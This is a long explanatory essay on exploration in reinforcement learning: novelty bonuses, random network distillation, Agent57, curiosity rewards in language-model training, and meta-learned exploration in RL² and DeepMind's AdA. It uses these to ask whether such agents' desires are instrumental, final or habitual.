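# Learned exploration and programmed curiosity in artificial agents: instrumental or final desires?

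## Two ways to make an agent explore, and the question about desire

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The program, called an agent, may control a robot, a video game character or a dot on a simulated grid. The agent has to explore, which means acting to gain information about its surroundings, often while giving up some immediate reward. Designers can make an agent explore in two main ways. They can add an extra reward, called a novelty bonus, for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. Or they can reward the agent only for completing tasks and train it on many different ones, so that it learns to explore because exploring helps it complete them.

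Suppose one agent of each kind enters the same unfamiliar maze. The first receives a point for each new room it enters. The second receives a point only for reaching the exit, and it has already trained on thousands of other mazes with exits in different places. For a while, the two behave much alike. Each goes from room to room, looks into side passages and seldom enters the same dead end twice, so an onlooker might well call both of them curious.

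If these agents want anything, the first may want new rooms, while the second may want the exit and look into rooms only in order to find it. This natural interpretation infers the agents' desires directly from the rewards their designers chose, and that inference needs more support than it usually gets.

### Reward, return and the cost of exploring

At each step the agent observes a state (here, the room it is in), takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number and may be zero. The rule by which it chooses actions in states is its policy. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, and in tasks without a fixed end researchers give later rewards less weight. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write this discounted return as

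G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.9, a point for reaching the exit at step 10 adds about 0.35 to the return. The same point at step 20 adds about 0.12, so a policy that dawdles scores worse.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The agent has to estimate these values from experience. A state's value can differ widely from its reward. A corridor where the agent never receives a point has a high value if it leads to the exit. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a family of methods in which a rise in the predicted return acts as a reward. The rise strengthens the action that caused it, so the agent can learn before it reaches the exit. Barto compares this to secondary reinforcement in animals,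 where a stimulus that has often accompanied food comes to reinforce behavior on its own. An agent with a single source of reward can therefore come to learn from many other things much as it learns from rewards.

Exploring competes with exploiting, which means using what the agent already knows to collect reward. Amin and colleagues write that an agent that sees only a small part of its environment will make bad decisions because it knows too little, while one that concentrates on the unseen parts can miss reward available immediately.

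For the second agent, whether exploring is worthwhile depends on how much it can use what it learns afterwards. Suppose it knows a 20-step route to the exit and finds an untried passage at the start. There is a one in four chance that the passage leads out in 10 steps. Otherwise it is a dead end, and going in and back takes 6 steps. If the agent will run the maze only once more, trying the passage takes 22 steps on average, against 20 for the known route. If it will run the maze five more times and can remember what it finds, trying the passage on the first run brings the average total down to 92 steps, against 100 for the known route. The number of remaining runs does not matter in this way for the agent with the bonus, because an unvisited room at the end of the passage earns it a point even on the last run.

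Nobody rewards the second agent for searching, so it has to learn this trade-off from the task reward. The usual method is meta-reinforcement learning, which places one learning process inside another. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook that trains in many kitchens so that it can quickly learn its way around a new one, where the pots may be in any cabinet. In one standard design, the agent is a neural network with a memory. It attempts the same task several times in a row and keeps its memory between attempts, so what it finds on the first can guide the second. This fast adaptation within one task is the inner loop. The outer loop is the slower process that adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix how it responds to its inputs, to raise the total reward over the whole series of attempts, across many tasks.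 Since later attempts count toward that total, a search that lowers the reward at the start can still raise the total, and the outer loop then adjusts the weights to produce such searches. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the inner loop can go on learning after training, when the weights are frozen, because it runs in the network's changing activity.

### Kinds of desire, and habit

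An instrumental desire is a desire for something only because one expects it to serve something else one wants. A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake. The difference shows when the thing desired no longer serves the other goal. Suppose a commuter studies the railway timetable to get to work, and then the line closes. If he loses interest in the timetable, his desire was instrumental, but if he keeps studying it because he likes timetables, he has a final desire.

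Two complications matter later. The commuter has to know that the line has closed, because a man who has not heard the news will go on consulting the timetable for purely instrumental reasons. And a person can want one thing in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) has the example of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. Cutting the link would presumably weaken a mixed desire of this sort without ending it. (The encyclopedia's word for a final desire is "intrinsic". Machine-learning researchers also speak of intrinsic rewards, by which they often mean novelty bonuses, and it would beg the question to use one word for both.)

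A separate distinction concerns where an appetite came from. A basic appetite comes directly from the agent's reward system. A derived appetite is one that the agent acquired because its object served another appetite. Derived appetites can be instrumental or final, as the desire for money shows. A child learns that money buys sweets and wants it for that reason, so the appetite is derived and, at this stage, instrumental. Some people later come to want money for its own sake and would go on saving even if they knew they could never spend any of it. Their appetite has become final, but it is still derived because its origin has not changed.

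The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has proposed how something useful could come to be wanted for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his proposal with an infant who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. Its mother's presence often comes just before both. If the infant notices the connection, it will want her presence as a means. But whether or not it notices, the learning that follows each satisfaction tends to attach to her presence too, and in time the infant wants it for its own sake. The proposal is contested and concerns people, but on this account reward learning alone can produce a final desire, without any reasoning from means to ends.

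Psychologists once disagreed about the same distinction of origin in animal exploration. Clark Hull's theory of the 1940s traced all behavior either to primary drives, such as hunger and thirst, or to drives derived from them through learning. Exploration was hard to explain in these terms. Barto recounts that hungry rats would under some conditions explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, that rats would cross electrified grids to reach new places, and that monkeys would press a bar to look out of a window. Most psychologists concluded that the urge to explore was not derived from the other drives, for two main reasons. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. The opportunity to explore also keeps its power to motivate without further pairing with a primary reward, whereas a secondary reinforcer loses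 its power unless the pairing recurs.

The early start of exploration is evidence about where the appetite for it came from. Its persistence is evidence that the appetite does not still depend on its link with food, but an appetite that was originally derived from food and later became final would also persist. The same ambiguity arises with artificial agents, although their training history is at least on record.

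Some behavior involves no desire for its result. A habit, for example, is a disposition to act in a certain kind of situation that does not depend on representing or wanting the outcome. This is a problem for the simplest theory of desire, which holds that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this theory, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. A common revision requires that she be disposed to do whatever she believes will bring the thing about, and a stutterer has no such disposition. The revised theory suggests a test for agents in a maze. An agent that wants the contents of a closed room should try another door when the usual one sticks, while an agent that merely has a habit of pushing doors may keep pushing.

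We can't infer much about an agent's desires just from the fact that it has a policy. Barto likens a policy to the stimulus-response rules of animal learning theory, which sounds like pure habit, but he adds that more complicated agents learn models of their environments and plan with them. An inner loop formed during training could resemble either habit or planning.

### What the designers wanted, what the signal paid for, what the agent pursues

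Talk about what an agent "wants" often conflates three things: the designers' aim, the training signal, and what the agent itself pursues. The first two can differ even in a very simple case. In *Exercises 06*, a university problem sheet, Schmidhuber, Graves and colleagues ask students to imagine a robot that receives +1 for escaping from a maze and zero at all other times, and that is meant to maximize total reward. After a lot of training, the robot is no better at escaping. The students are asked whether the designer has communicated what the robot should achieve. Arguably the designer has not. Without discounting, the total is 1 whether the robot escapes after 20 steps or 20,000, so if the designer wanted a quick escape, the signal does not reward it. A small penalty for each step would fix this.

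Even a faultless training signal does not determine what the agent will pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that a model trained on an objective may learn to pursue a proxy for it instead. This can happen when a feature of the environment is correlated with the reward throughout training but not afterward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines this failure for learning systems in general. In new conditions, the system still has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behavior fits a different goal that fit the training conditions equally well.

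This doubt applies to the second agent in the maze. In its training mazes, entering unvisited rooms and finding the exit nearly always went together. Its reward record therefore fits both an agent that pursues the exit and enters unvisited rooms as a means to it, and an agent that pursues unvisited rooms and keeps coming upon exits. We can't tell which it is by watching it in more mazes of the same sort.

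The first agent is not exempt either. Its designers probably have no interest in rooms for their own sake, and added the bonus because an agent that sees more of a maze is more likely to find what they do care about. Novelty is thus a means for the designers, but their reasons have no bearing on whether it is a means for the agent. The reward signal is relevant, but the agent might have learned to seek something that merely accompanied new rooms in training, such as closed doors. Barto, who favors building curiosity into the reward function, warns that the reward function does not account for every aspect of an agent's motivation.

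With these distinctions in place, there are four claims to examine, one about agents with a bonus and three rival ones about agents that learned to explore from task reward:

1. A novelty bonus gives an agent a basic appetite for novelty, as the reward-based theory of desire would imply, since on that theory to want something for its own sake is for one's learning system to treat it as a reward.
2. Learned exploration is an instrumental desire: the agent seeks information because, and only as long as, it expects the information to bring more task reward.
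3. Learned exploration has become a final desire: the agent acquired the appetite because exploring served the task, but now seeks information even where it serves nothing else.
4. Learned exploration is a habit: training has left the agent with a disposition to search unfamiliar places, and there is no desire behind it, either for the information or for what the information might bring.

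## How programmed novelty bonuses work

The first of the four claims concerns agents whose designers have added a novelty bonus to the task reward. Judging it requires knowing what such a bonus pays for, how long it lasts and how it competes with the task. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, give the common form:

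rₜ = eₜ + β · iₜ

Here eₜ is the task reward at step t, iₜ is the novelty bonus, and β is a positive weight the designers choose. The agent learns to maximize the sum. Unlike most task rewards, the bonus depends on the agent's history, because it shrinks as a place becomes familiar. Designs differ mainly in how they measure novelty, although some use bonuses that cancel out over time and others let another learning process shape the bonus.

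### Counting visits

The simplest measure of novelty is a count of how many times the agent has visited a state. If that count is n, the bonus can be any quantity that falls as n rises. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note that earlier researchers used both 1/n and 1/√n.

Suppose the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a place, including the current one, and the weight is 1. A familiar place gives a task reward of 0.3 on every visit, and the agent has been there so often that its bonus is negligible. A new place gives no task reward, but its bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.71 on the second, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.302 on the eleventh and 0.289 on the twelfth. An agent that compared only immediate rewards would therefore choose the new place eleven times, giving up 3.3 points of task reward, and then return to the familiar one.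 With a weight of 2 it would return after 44 visits, and with a weight of 0.5 after two.

A real agent maximizes its return, so it also considers the rewards it can reach from the new place. If the place leads to other unvisited ones, the agent may keep passing through it long after the twelfth visit. Its value estimates can also lag behind a shrinking bonus because they come from past experience.

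Counting works in a small maze but not in a video game, where the agent sees images and almost never sees exactly the same one twice. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced the pseudo-count to deal with this. It requires a density model, which is a program that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens it has trained on. Let ρ be the model's probability for a screen, and ρ′ its probability for the same screen after training on it once more. The pseudo-count is then

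N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

and the bonus is 1/√N. If one more look raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9 and the bonus 0.72. If it raises the probability only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the model had little left to learn about that screen, so the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus 0.07. A screen that the agent has never seen can thus have a fairly high count if it resembles many that it has seen.

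### Errors of prediction

Another family of bonuses rewards the agent for reaching states that it failed to predict. If the agent had to predict the next image pixel by pixel, it would go on earning a bonus indefinitely for watching leaves move in a breeze. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* to argue that the agent should predict only what it can affect or what can affect it.

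The method first converts each screen into a list of 288 numbers, called features. One network, the inverse model, receives the features of two successive screens and learns to infer which action the agent took between them. This training leads the features to describe mostly what the agent's actions change, since nothing else helps to identify the action. A second network, the forward model, receives the current features and the action and predicts the next features. The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, multiplied by a constant. As the forward model improves on a familiar part of the game, the bonus there falls.

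Pathak and colleagues tested the method in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game, on a nine-room map where the agent received +1 for finding a vest and zero otherwise. When the vest was at least 270 steps away, an agent without the bonus scored zero and an agent with it scored 100%. At 350 steps, 66% of the runs with the bonus reached a perfect score and none of the others succeeded, but each method had only three runs. The researchers also replaced the bonus with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest, so extra reward alone does not produce the effect.

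Their experiments with the game Super Mario Bros. are more relevant to what such an agent might want, because the bonus was the only reward. The agent got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, although it received no direct reward for doing so. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, where its bonus soon runs out. If the agent wanted anything, it may have wanted new screens and dealt with enemies as a means to reach them.

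The researchers then ran the policy from the first level on the third, without further training. It covered an average distance of 319, against 12 for an agent trained from scratch on the third level for 1.5 million iterations. The policy network receives only images, so the bonus could affect the agent's actions in this test only through the weights it had shaped during earlier training. When the researchers continued training the agent on the third level with the bonus, however, the average distance fell to 97. The agent had reached a point it could not get past and could already predict what came before, so it received almost no bonus and its policy gradually deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this loosely to boredom. Any test of whether an appetite persists therefore has to specify whether the agent's weights are fixed or it is still learning from a bonus that has run out.

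### Random network distillation and Montezuma's Revenge

Burda and colleagues made the prediction problem arbitrary. They start with a neural network whose weights are random and never change, the target network. Given a screen, it outputs a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, the predictor, trains on the screens the agent encounters and learns to produce the same numbers as the target. Its error is the bonus:

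i(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the error is low for familiar screens and high for unfamiliar ones. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying share of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on fresh ones. Since the target always gives the same output for the same screen, the method also avoids one cause of a known failure of prediction bonuses, in which an agent becomes fixated on an unpredictable screen.

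The agent estimates its future task reward and its future bonus separately and adds the two, which lets the designers treat them differently. The task reward estimate stops where the game is lost, because otherwise the agent could lose on purpose and collect the same early points again and again. The bonus estimate continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player who attempts a difficult jump to a suspected secret room. If she loses, she has to spend time getting back there, but she can still discover the room later.

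Burda and colleagues tested the method on Atari games in which points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the most notorious of these, the player searches a building full of traps for keys and treasure, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The table compares the average scores they report at the end of training with those of the same learning algorithm without a bonus and of an average human player.

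| Game | With the bonus | Without it | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The best single game of Montezuma's Revenge reached 17,500 points. It came from a run that visited all 24 rooms of the first level and completed the level once. Even agents trained only on the bonus, not the score, consistently found more than half of the rooms. They earned points along the way by collecting the keys they needed to enter new rooms. But their scores were not consistently high, because they had no incentive to repeat an interaction once it was familiar.

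Burda and colleagues also watched the agent play. Once it had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, as judged by its own estimate of future task reward, it often began to approach dangerous objects repeatedly. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behavior in Pitfall!. Their tentative explanation is that dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the bonus for them high. This observation comes from watching games, not from a count or a controlled comparison. The behavior does fit the agent's reward, because with no more task reward within reach, the agent could increase its total only through the bonus.

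The bonus was less effective where a discovery required long preparation. The last room of the first level lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works only once, so to reach the room the player has to leave two easier doors closed and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave the agent too little incentive to save its keys, and that the agent rarely found this strategy.

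### The comparison across Atari games

Researchers had often tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge and combined them with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which made it hard to tell how much the bonuses contributed. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) therefore added several bonuses to the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, and tested them on 60 Atari games. The bonuses included two kinds of pseudo-count, the prediction error of Pathak and colleagues, and random network distillation. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, a crude method in which the agent usually takes the action it rates best but occasionally takes a random one.

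The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge. Random network distillation and both pseudo-counts averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the baseline, while the prediction-error bonus gained much less. On the six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore with rare rewards, the bonuses did not differ visibly from the baseline, except on Gravitar, where the baseline did significantly better. Across all 60 games, each bonus raised scores in a few and lowered them by about as much in others. Neither tuning two of the bonuses on a different set of games nor extending training from 200 million to a billion frames changed this overall pattern. On Montezuma's Revenge, the longer training helped only random network distillation.

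One explanation Ali Taïga and colleagues offer is that Rainbow already provides some of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experience and replays the important parts more often, so the agent can learn a lot from a rare event without having to return to it. For random network distillation, they say in the 2019 version of their paper that they tested only the bonus and left out other techniques that had been critical to the original paper's final score. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the bonus as a general improvement than against the complete method.

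Designers have to fit a bonus closely to its use. Ali Taïga and colleagues, for example, tried a range of weights on Montezuma's Revenge and chose 0.1 for one pseudo-count, 0.0005 for the other, 0.005 for the prediction error and 0.00005 for random network distillation. The weights partly reflect the different scales of the bonuses, so they can't be read as relative strengths of curiosity. Ali Taïga and colleagues also note that a bonus can lower scores by distorting what the agent is rewarded for.

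### Agent57

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, avoided choosing a single weight for the bonus. Their agent, developed at DeepMind, learns 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight and discount factor. One policy has a weight of zero, and policies with higher weights discount the future more steeply. The bonus combines two measures of novelty. One compares the current screen with others from the same game and fades quickly. The other uses random network distillation to track novelty over all of training, and multiplies the first by a factor between 1 and 5.

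The agent has one network that estimates future task reward and another that estimates future bonus. Both receive the number of the policy as an input. For policy j, the estimated value of an action is

Qⱼ = Qⱼᵉ + βⱼ · Qⱼⁱ

where Qⱼᵉ is the estimate for the task, Qⱼⁱ the estimate for the bonus, and βⱼ the policy's weight. The policy with a weight of zero ignores the second estimate entirely.

A small test environment shows how much these policies can differ. An agent and a coin start at random positions in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts at most 200 steps. The policy with weight zero does best by taking the shortest path to the coin. A policy with a large enough weight does best by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square, because touching the coin would stop it from reaching new squares. Puigdomènech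 Badia and colleagues point out that the conflict would disappear if the episode continued after the agent took the coin. Both kinds of policy could then start by fetching it, which would make them much harder to tell apart.

Before each game, a separate algorithm selects which of the 32 policies will play. It favors those that have recently earned the most task reward, though it sometimes tries others. The novelty bonus influences how each policy acts but isn't counted in this selection. In several games, such as Gravitar and Beam Rider, exploratory policies did best early in training and policies with less weight on novelty did best later. In Hero, a high weight generally stayed best throughout training. We can't tell from the rewards alone whether "the agent" has an appetite for novelty, because the policy with a novelty weight of zero gets no reward for novelty but shares its networks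 with policies that do.

Agent57 was the first agent of its kind to exceed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in its test set. It passed that benchmark on 51 of them within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for the last, Skiing. Later researchers worked on reducing the number of frames needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that in the game Alien, Agent57 averaged about 3,100 points after a billion frames, while a newer agent called MEME averaged about 83,700.

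### Bonuses in the training of language models

The idea behind the Atari results has since been applied to training language models. In a common form of this training, the model writes several answers to a problem, such as a math problem, and receives a reward for each correct one. The model then becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that earned more reward, and may settle too early on a few ways of reasoning. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) cites evidence that a model's answers can become less diverse as training proceeds, and adds what it calls a curiosity reward to counteract this.

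The novelty bonus depends on the probability the model assigns to each next step of its own reasoning. Less probable steps get a larger bonus, and a penalty term prevents a few extremely improbable words from dominating. The other part of the reward scores answers without an answer key, by how consistent the model's different lines of reasoning are with one another. That comparison is informative only if the lines differ.

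*Count Counts* (2025) adapts the older count-based bonus. A bonus at every word could make the model explore aimlessly, so the method filters it. For example, when the model solves mathematics problems without tools, any program code it writes earns no bonus. The method also discards isolated spikes in the bonus and keeps longer stretches of text where it is high. It then adds the scaled result to the advantage, the quantity that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages an answer. *ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Answers with similar meanings have similar embeddings. This requires no additional training, unlike the predictor in random network distillation. But *ExTra* also changes how the model generates its answers in training, so a gain from the whole method would not show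 what the novelty measure contributed. The Atari comparison is a good reason to separate the effects of these two changes.

Some of these systems use curiosity without a reward. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps and looks up outside information when it is uncertain about an app it has not seen before. Its designers wrote this rule themselves, so the agent doesn't need a bonus to learn it.

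*CDE* (2025) ties the bonus most closely to the task. It uses two signs of novelty: how surprising the model finds its own answer, and how much several networks that estimate the answer's value disagree. For the first of these, the method multiplies the surprise B by a scaling factor α and caps the result at a fraction of the task reward r:

bonus = the smaller of α · B and |r| / κ

With κ set to 4, an answer with a task reward of 1 could earn at most 0.25 for being surprising. If wrong answers receive a task reward of zero, their cap is also zero, so surprise adds to the reward only when the answer is correct. In the room with the coin, a policy could earn more by seeking new squares than by completing the task, and its behavior showed which of the two it was pursuing. A capped bonus removes that conflict from training, so a model that sought surprise for its own sake and one that sought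 it only as a means to correct answers could earn the same rewards.

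## How agents learn to explore from task reward alone

The other three claims concern agents that receive reward only for doing the task, with no novelty bonus. Some of these agents still search unfamiliar places thoroughly and give up reward to do so. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic method at about the same time.

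### The training procedure

Both papers use the design described earlier, in which the agent keeps its memory through several attempts at one task, such as finding the exit of a maze, and the outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. The memory is a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity at each step depends partly on its activity at the step before. At each step the network receives its current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed that action.

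The agent starts each new task with an empty memory, so only its weights carry anything over from one maze to the next. The weights can store a way of finding exits, but storing the position of one exit wouldn't help, since the next maze will have its exit somewhere else. The agent also needs the reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input and changed nothing else, the agent did no better than chance on simple choice tasks.

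Duan and colleagues train the agent to maximize its discounted return over all its attempts at the same task. In their maze experiment, the agent loses 0.04 points for every step. Suppose that on its first attempt it takes 10 extra steps to look around a corner, and sees a shortcut that saves it 15 steps on the second attempt. Ignoring discounting, the agent loses 0.4 points by looking and saves 0.6, so its total rises by 0.2 and the outer loop makes such looks more probable. If training counted only the first attempt, the agent would lose 0.4 points and gain nothing, and the outer loop would make such looks less probable. Discounting reduces the benefit of looking because the saving comes later. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60% of its full value.

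The outer loop responds only to reward, and nothing in the procedure labels the look as exploration. In a single maze, the loop will reinforce a pointless detour that happened to come before a lucky second attempt. Over thousands of mazes, the luck averages out, and the loop reinforces the kinds of action that tend to help later.

At the start of training, an agent benefits from looking around corners only if it can already use what it sees, but it can learn to use what it sees only if it sometimes looks. Randomness gets training past this problem. The policy gives each action a probability, and an untrained agent acts more or less at random, so some of its moves reveal something useful by accident. The outer loop can then improve the agent's searching and remembering together.

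### Slot machines

The simplest test is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly chooses among several arms and has to learn from the rewards which is best. Duan and colleagues gave each arm its own probability of yielding 1 point and drew new probabilities for every task. They compared the trained agent with established strategies, including the Gittins index, which is mathematically optimal under certain assumptions.

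With 10 pulls and 5 arms, the agent averaged 6.7 points, the Gittins index 6.6 and random choice 5.0. A greedy strategy, which always pulls the arm with the best record so far, also averaged 6.6, so this result is weak evidence that the agent had learned to explore. The longest and largest bandit, with 500 pulls and 50 arms, is more informative, because the agent averaged 438.9 points, more than the greedy strategy's 402.8 but less than the Gittins index's 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it did as well as the index itself, so the network was capable of exploring better than it had learned to from reward.

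Duan and colleagues also compared their trained agent with a strategy that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. The environments had ten states and five actions, with rewards and transitions drawn at random. With 10 attempts at each environment, the agent averaged 156.2 points and the bonus strategy 150.2. With 100 attempts, the bonus strategy did better, averaging 1,935.1 points to the agent's 1,913.7. They suggest that 10 attempts are too few to learn the whole environment, and that their agent had learned to stop exploring sooner. A fixed bonus doesn't adjust to the time available unless its designers build that in.

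In an ordinary bandit, a pull that provides information about an arm may also provide a payout, so it is hard to tell whether the agent pulled the arm for information or for reward. Wang and colleagues designed a bandit with 11 arms that separates the two. Of the first ten arms, nine pay 1 point and one, the target, pays 5. The target's position changes from task to task. The eleventh arm pays the target's number divided by ten, which is never more than 1 point. A payout of 0.2, for example, means that arm 2 is the target. The agent has five pulls per task.

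On the first pull the agent can't know where the target is, so each of the first ten arms pays 1.4 points on average, and the eleventh pays 0.55. An agent that maximized only its next reward would never choose the eleventh arm. The trained agent was never rewarded for gaining information, but it pulled the eleventh arm once, at the start, and pulled the target the other four times.

Two standard strategies did worse. Thompson sampling, which chooses each arm with the probability that it is best, searched among the first ten arms until it found the target. An upper-confidence-bound strategy tried every arm once, even if it had already found the target. It adds a bonus for arms with few pulls, much like the Atari bonuses based on visit counts, regardless of whether the agent still needs the information.

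The payouts never vary within a task, so one pull of the eleventh arm gives the agent enough information to work out all of them. An agent that wanted information for its own sake would also have nothing left to look for, so the trained agent's restraint doesn't show that it wanted information only as a means. Researchers could distinguish either desire from a habit of starting with the eleventh arm by giving the agent the answer in advance.

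Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how closely learned exploration fits the training tasks. They trained some agents on two-armed bandits whose two reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a result from either arm was informative about both. They trained other agents on bandits with unrelated arms. On each kind of bandit, the agents trained on that kind did better than the agents trained on the other. The agents had apparently learned to search in a way that relied on the structure of their training tasks, and they kept searching that way on bandits without that structure.

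### Searching the same maze twice

In Duan and colleagues' experiment, the agent had to find a target in a small maze while seeing only the view in front of it. It earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost a little for each step and each collision with a wall. It trained on 1,000 mazes and was then tested on 1,000 others, with two attempts at each.

In the best training run, successful first attempts took 52.4 steps on average and successful second attempts took 39.1. The second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of the mazes. When Duan and colleagues allowed five attempts, the agent did not improve after the second, perhaps because it had trained with only two. The third, fourth and fifth attempts took between 42 and 44 steps. Other training runs, which differed only in their random initial weights, produced very different results.

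Occasionally the agent found the target on the first attempt but still went searching on the second. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the agent forgetting where the target was, though they did not test this explanation. An agent that has forgotten the target's position has an instrumental reason to search again, so continued exploration is evidence of a final desire to explore only if the agent still has the information it needs to go straight to the goal.

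### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) traces a line of development from RL² to DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent (AdA). Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with uneven terrain and colored objects (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). In each task, the agent earns reward for as long as it satisfies a goal, such as holding a black cube.

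A system of production rules makes exploration necessary. A rule might specify that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. A task can have several such rules, and the designers hide some or all of them from the agent. Some rules are dead ends, which can use up objects the agent needs and make the task unsolvable. Bauer and colleagues included these to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it could find.

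An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then returns to its initial state, but AdA keeps its memory. In training, AdA had between one and six attempts at each task. The tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, which combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of goals and rules. AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network used in current language models, which can directly access stored records of earlier steps. AdA also receives the number of attempts it has left.

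Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks without changing its weights. They scored its last attempt at each task against the reward of a version of AdA trained further on those tasks. More attempts raised AdA's score on more than 80% of the tasks. The gain from a second attempt was especially large, but AdA kept improving with up to 13 attempts, more than twice the maximum in training. Beyond that it stopped adapting. A version trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour of play.

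"Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space" examines AdA's behavior most closely on a task called Wrong Pair Disappears. The player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys objects needed to make it. The terrain limits the player's view and has drops that the player cannot climb back up. With only one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations of objects until it found the solution or reached a dead end. With more attempts, it collected the right objects more directly and combined them sooner. After eight attempts, it scored close to the version with further training.

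Bauer and colleagues call the early behavior "hypothesis-driven exploration". They base this name on AdA's scores, its paths through the world and videos of it playing. These show an orderly search followed by refinement, but they can't show whether the network represents a hypothesis or expects anything from testing it.

To compare AdA with people, the researchers had 100 players practice on 23 tasks and then attempt 30 hand-written ones. People can't erase their memory of a task, so each player played each task only once, with a set number of attempts. Median scores rose with the number of attempts for both the players and AdA, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. Some players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. The players could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to push another, which rarely came up in AdA's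 training. AdA did better on a task that required very precise handling of objects.

### When AdA explores and when it stops

In another experiment, the version of AdA with further training acted as a teacher. It controlled the first attempt while AdA received the same images, and then AdA took over. On tasks that needed at most two rules, AdA tried various objects to find the right rule if it had seen no demonstration, but triggered the rule immediately if it had seen one. When the solution needed three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of the demonstrated rules and kept exploring.

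AdA's exploration therefore depended on what it still had to find out. This is evidence against a habit of trying things at the start of every task, whatever the agent has already seen. It can't show whether a desire for information would be instrumental or final, because a demonstration supplies the information AdA would seek in either case.

An agent that explores only for the sake of later reward should explore more when it has more attempts left. In the maze example at the beginning, trying an unknown passage was worthwhile with five runs to go but not with one. AdA's first-attempt score, however, was almost exactly the same whether it had one attempt or eight. If it had explored more with eight attempts, its first score should probably have been lower than with one.

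Bauer and colleagues suggest that exploring the same way regardless of the number of attempts may be the best policy in XLand, where an agent that can't see the rules has to try things even if it has only one attempt. Alternatively, they suggest that training may have made AdA favor early rewards, since it counted the reward from every attempt and discounted later ones. Equal scores don't prove that AdA behaved the same way, but there is no sign here that it gave up more early reward to explore when it had more attempts to use what it learned.

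Two of the hand-written tasks punish exploration. In Don't Act, the player earns reward from the start, but touching an object destroys it and makes further reward impossible. In Don't Peek, looking at an object destroys it, so the best strategy is to stare at the sky. The player can't know this on the first attempt, and if it looks, it loses the reward whatever its motives. It would be much better evidence of a desire to see things if an agent kept looking on later attempts, after showing that it could connect looking with the loss.

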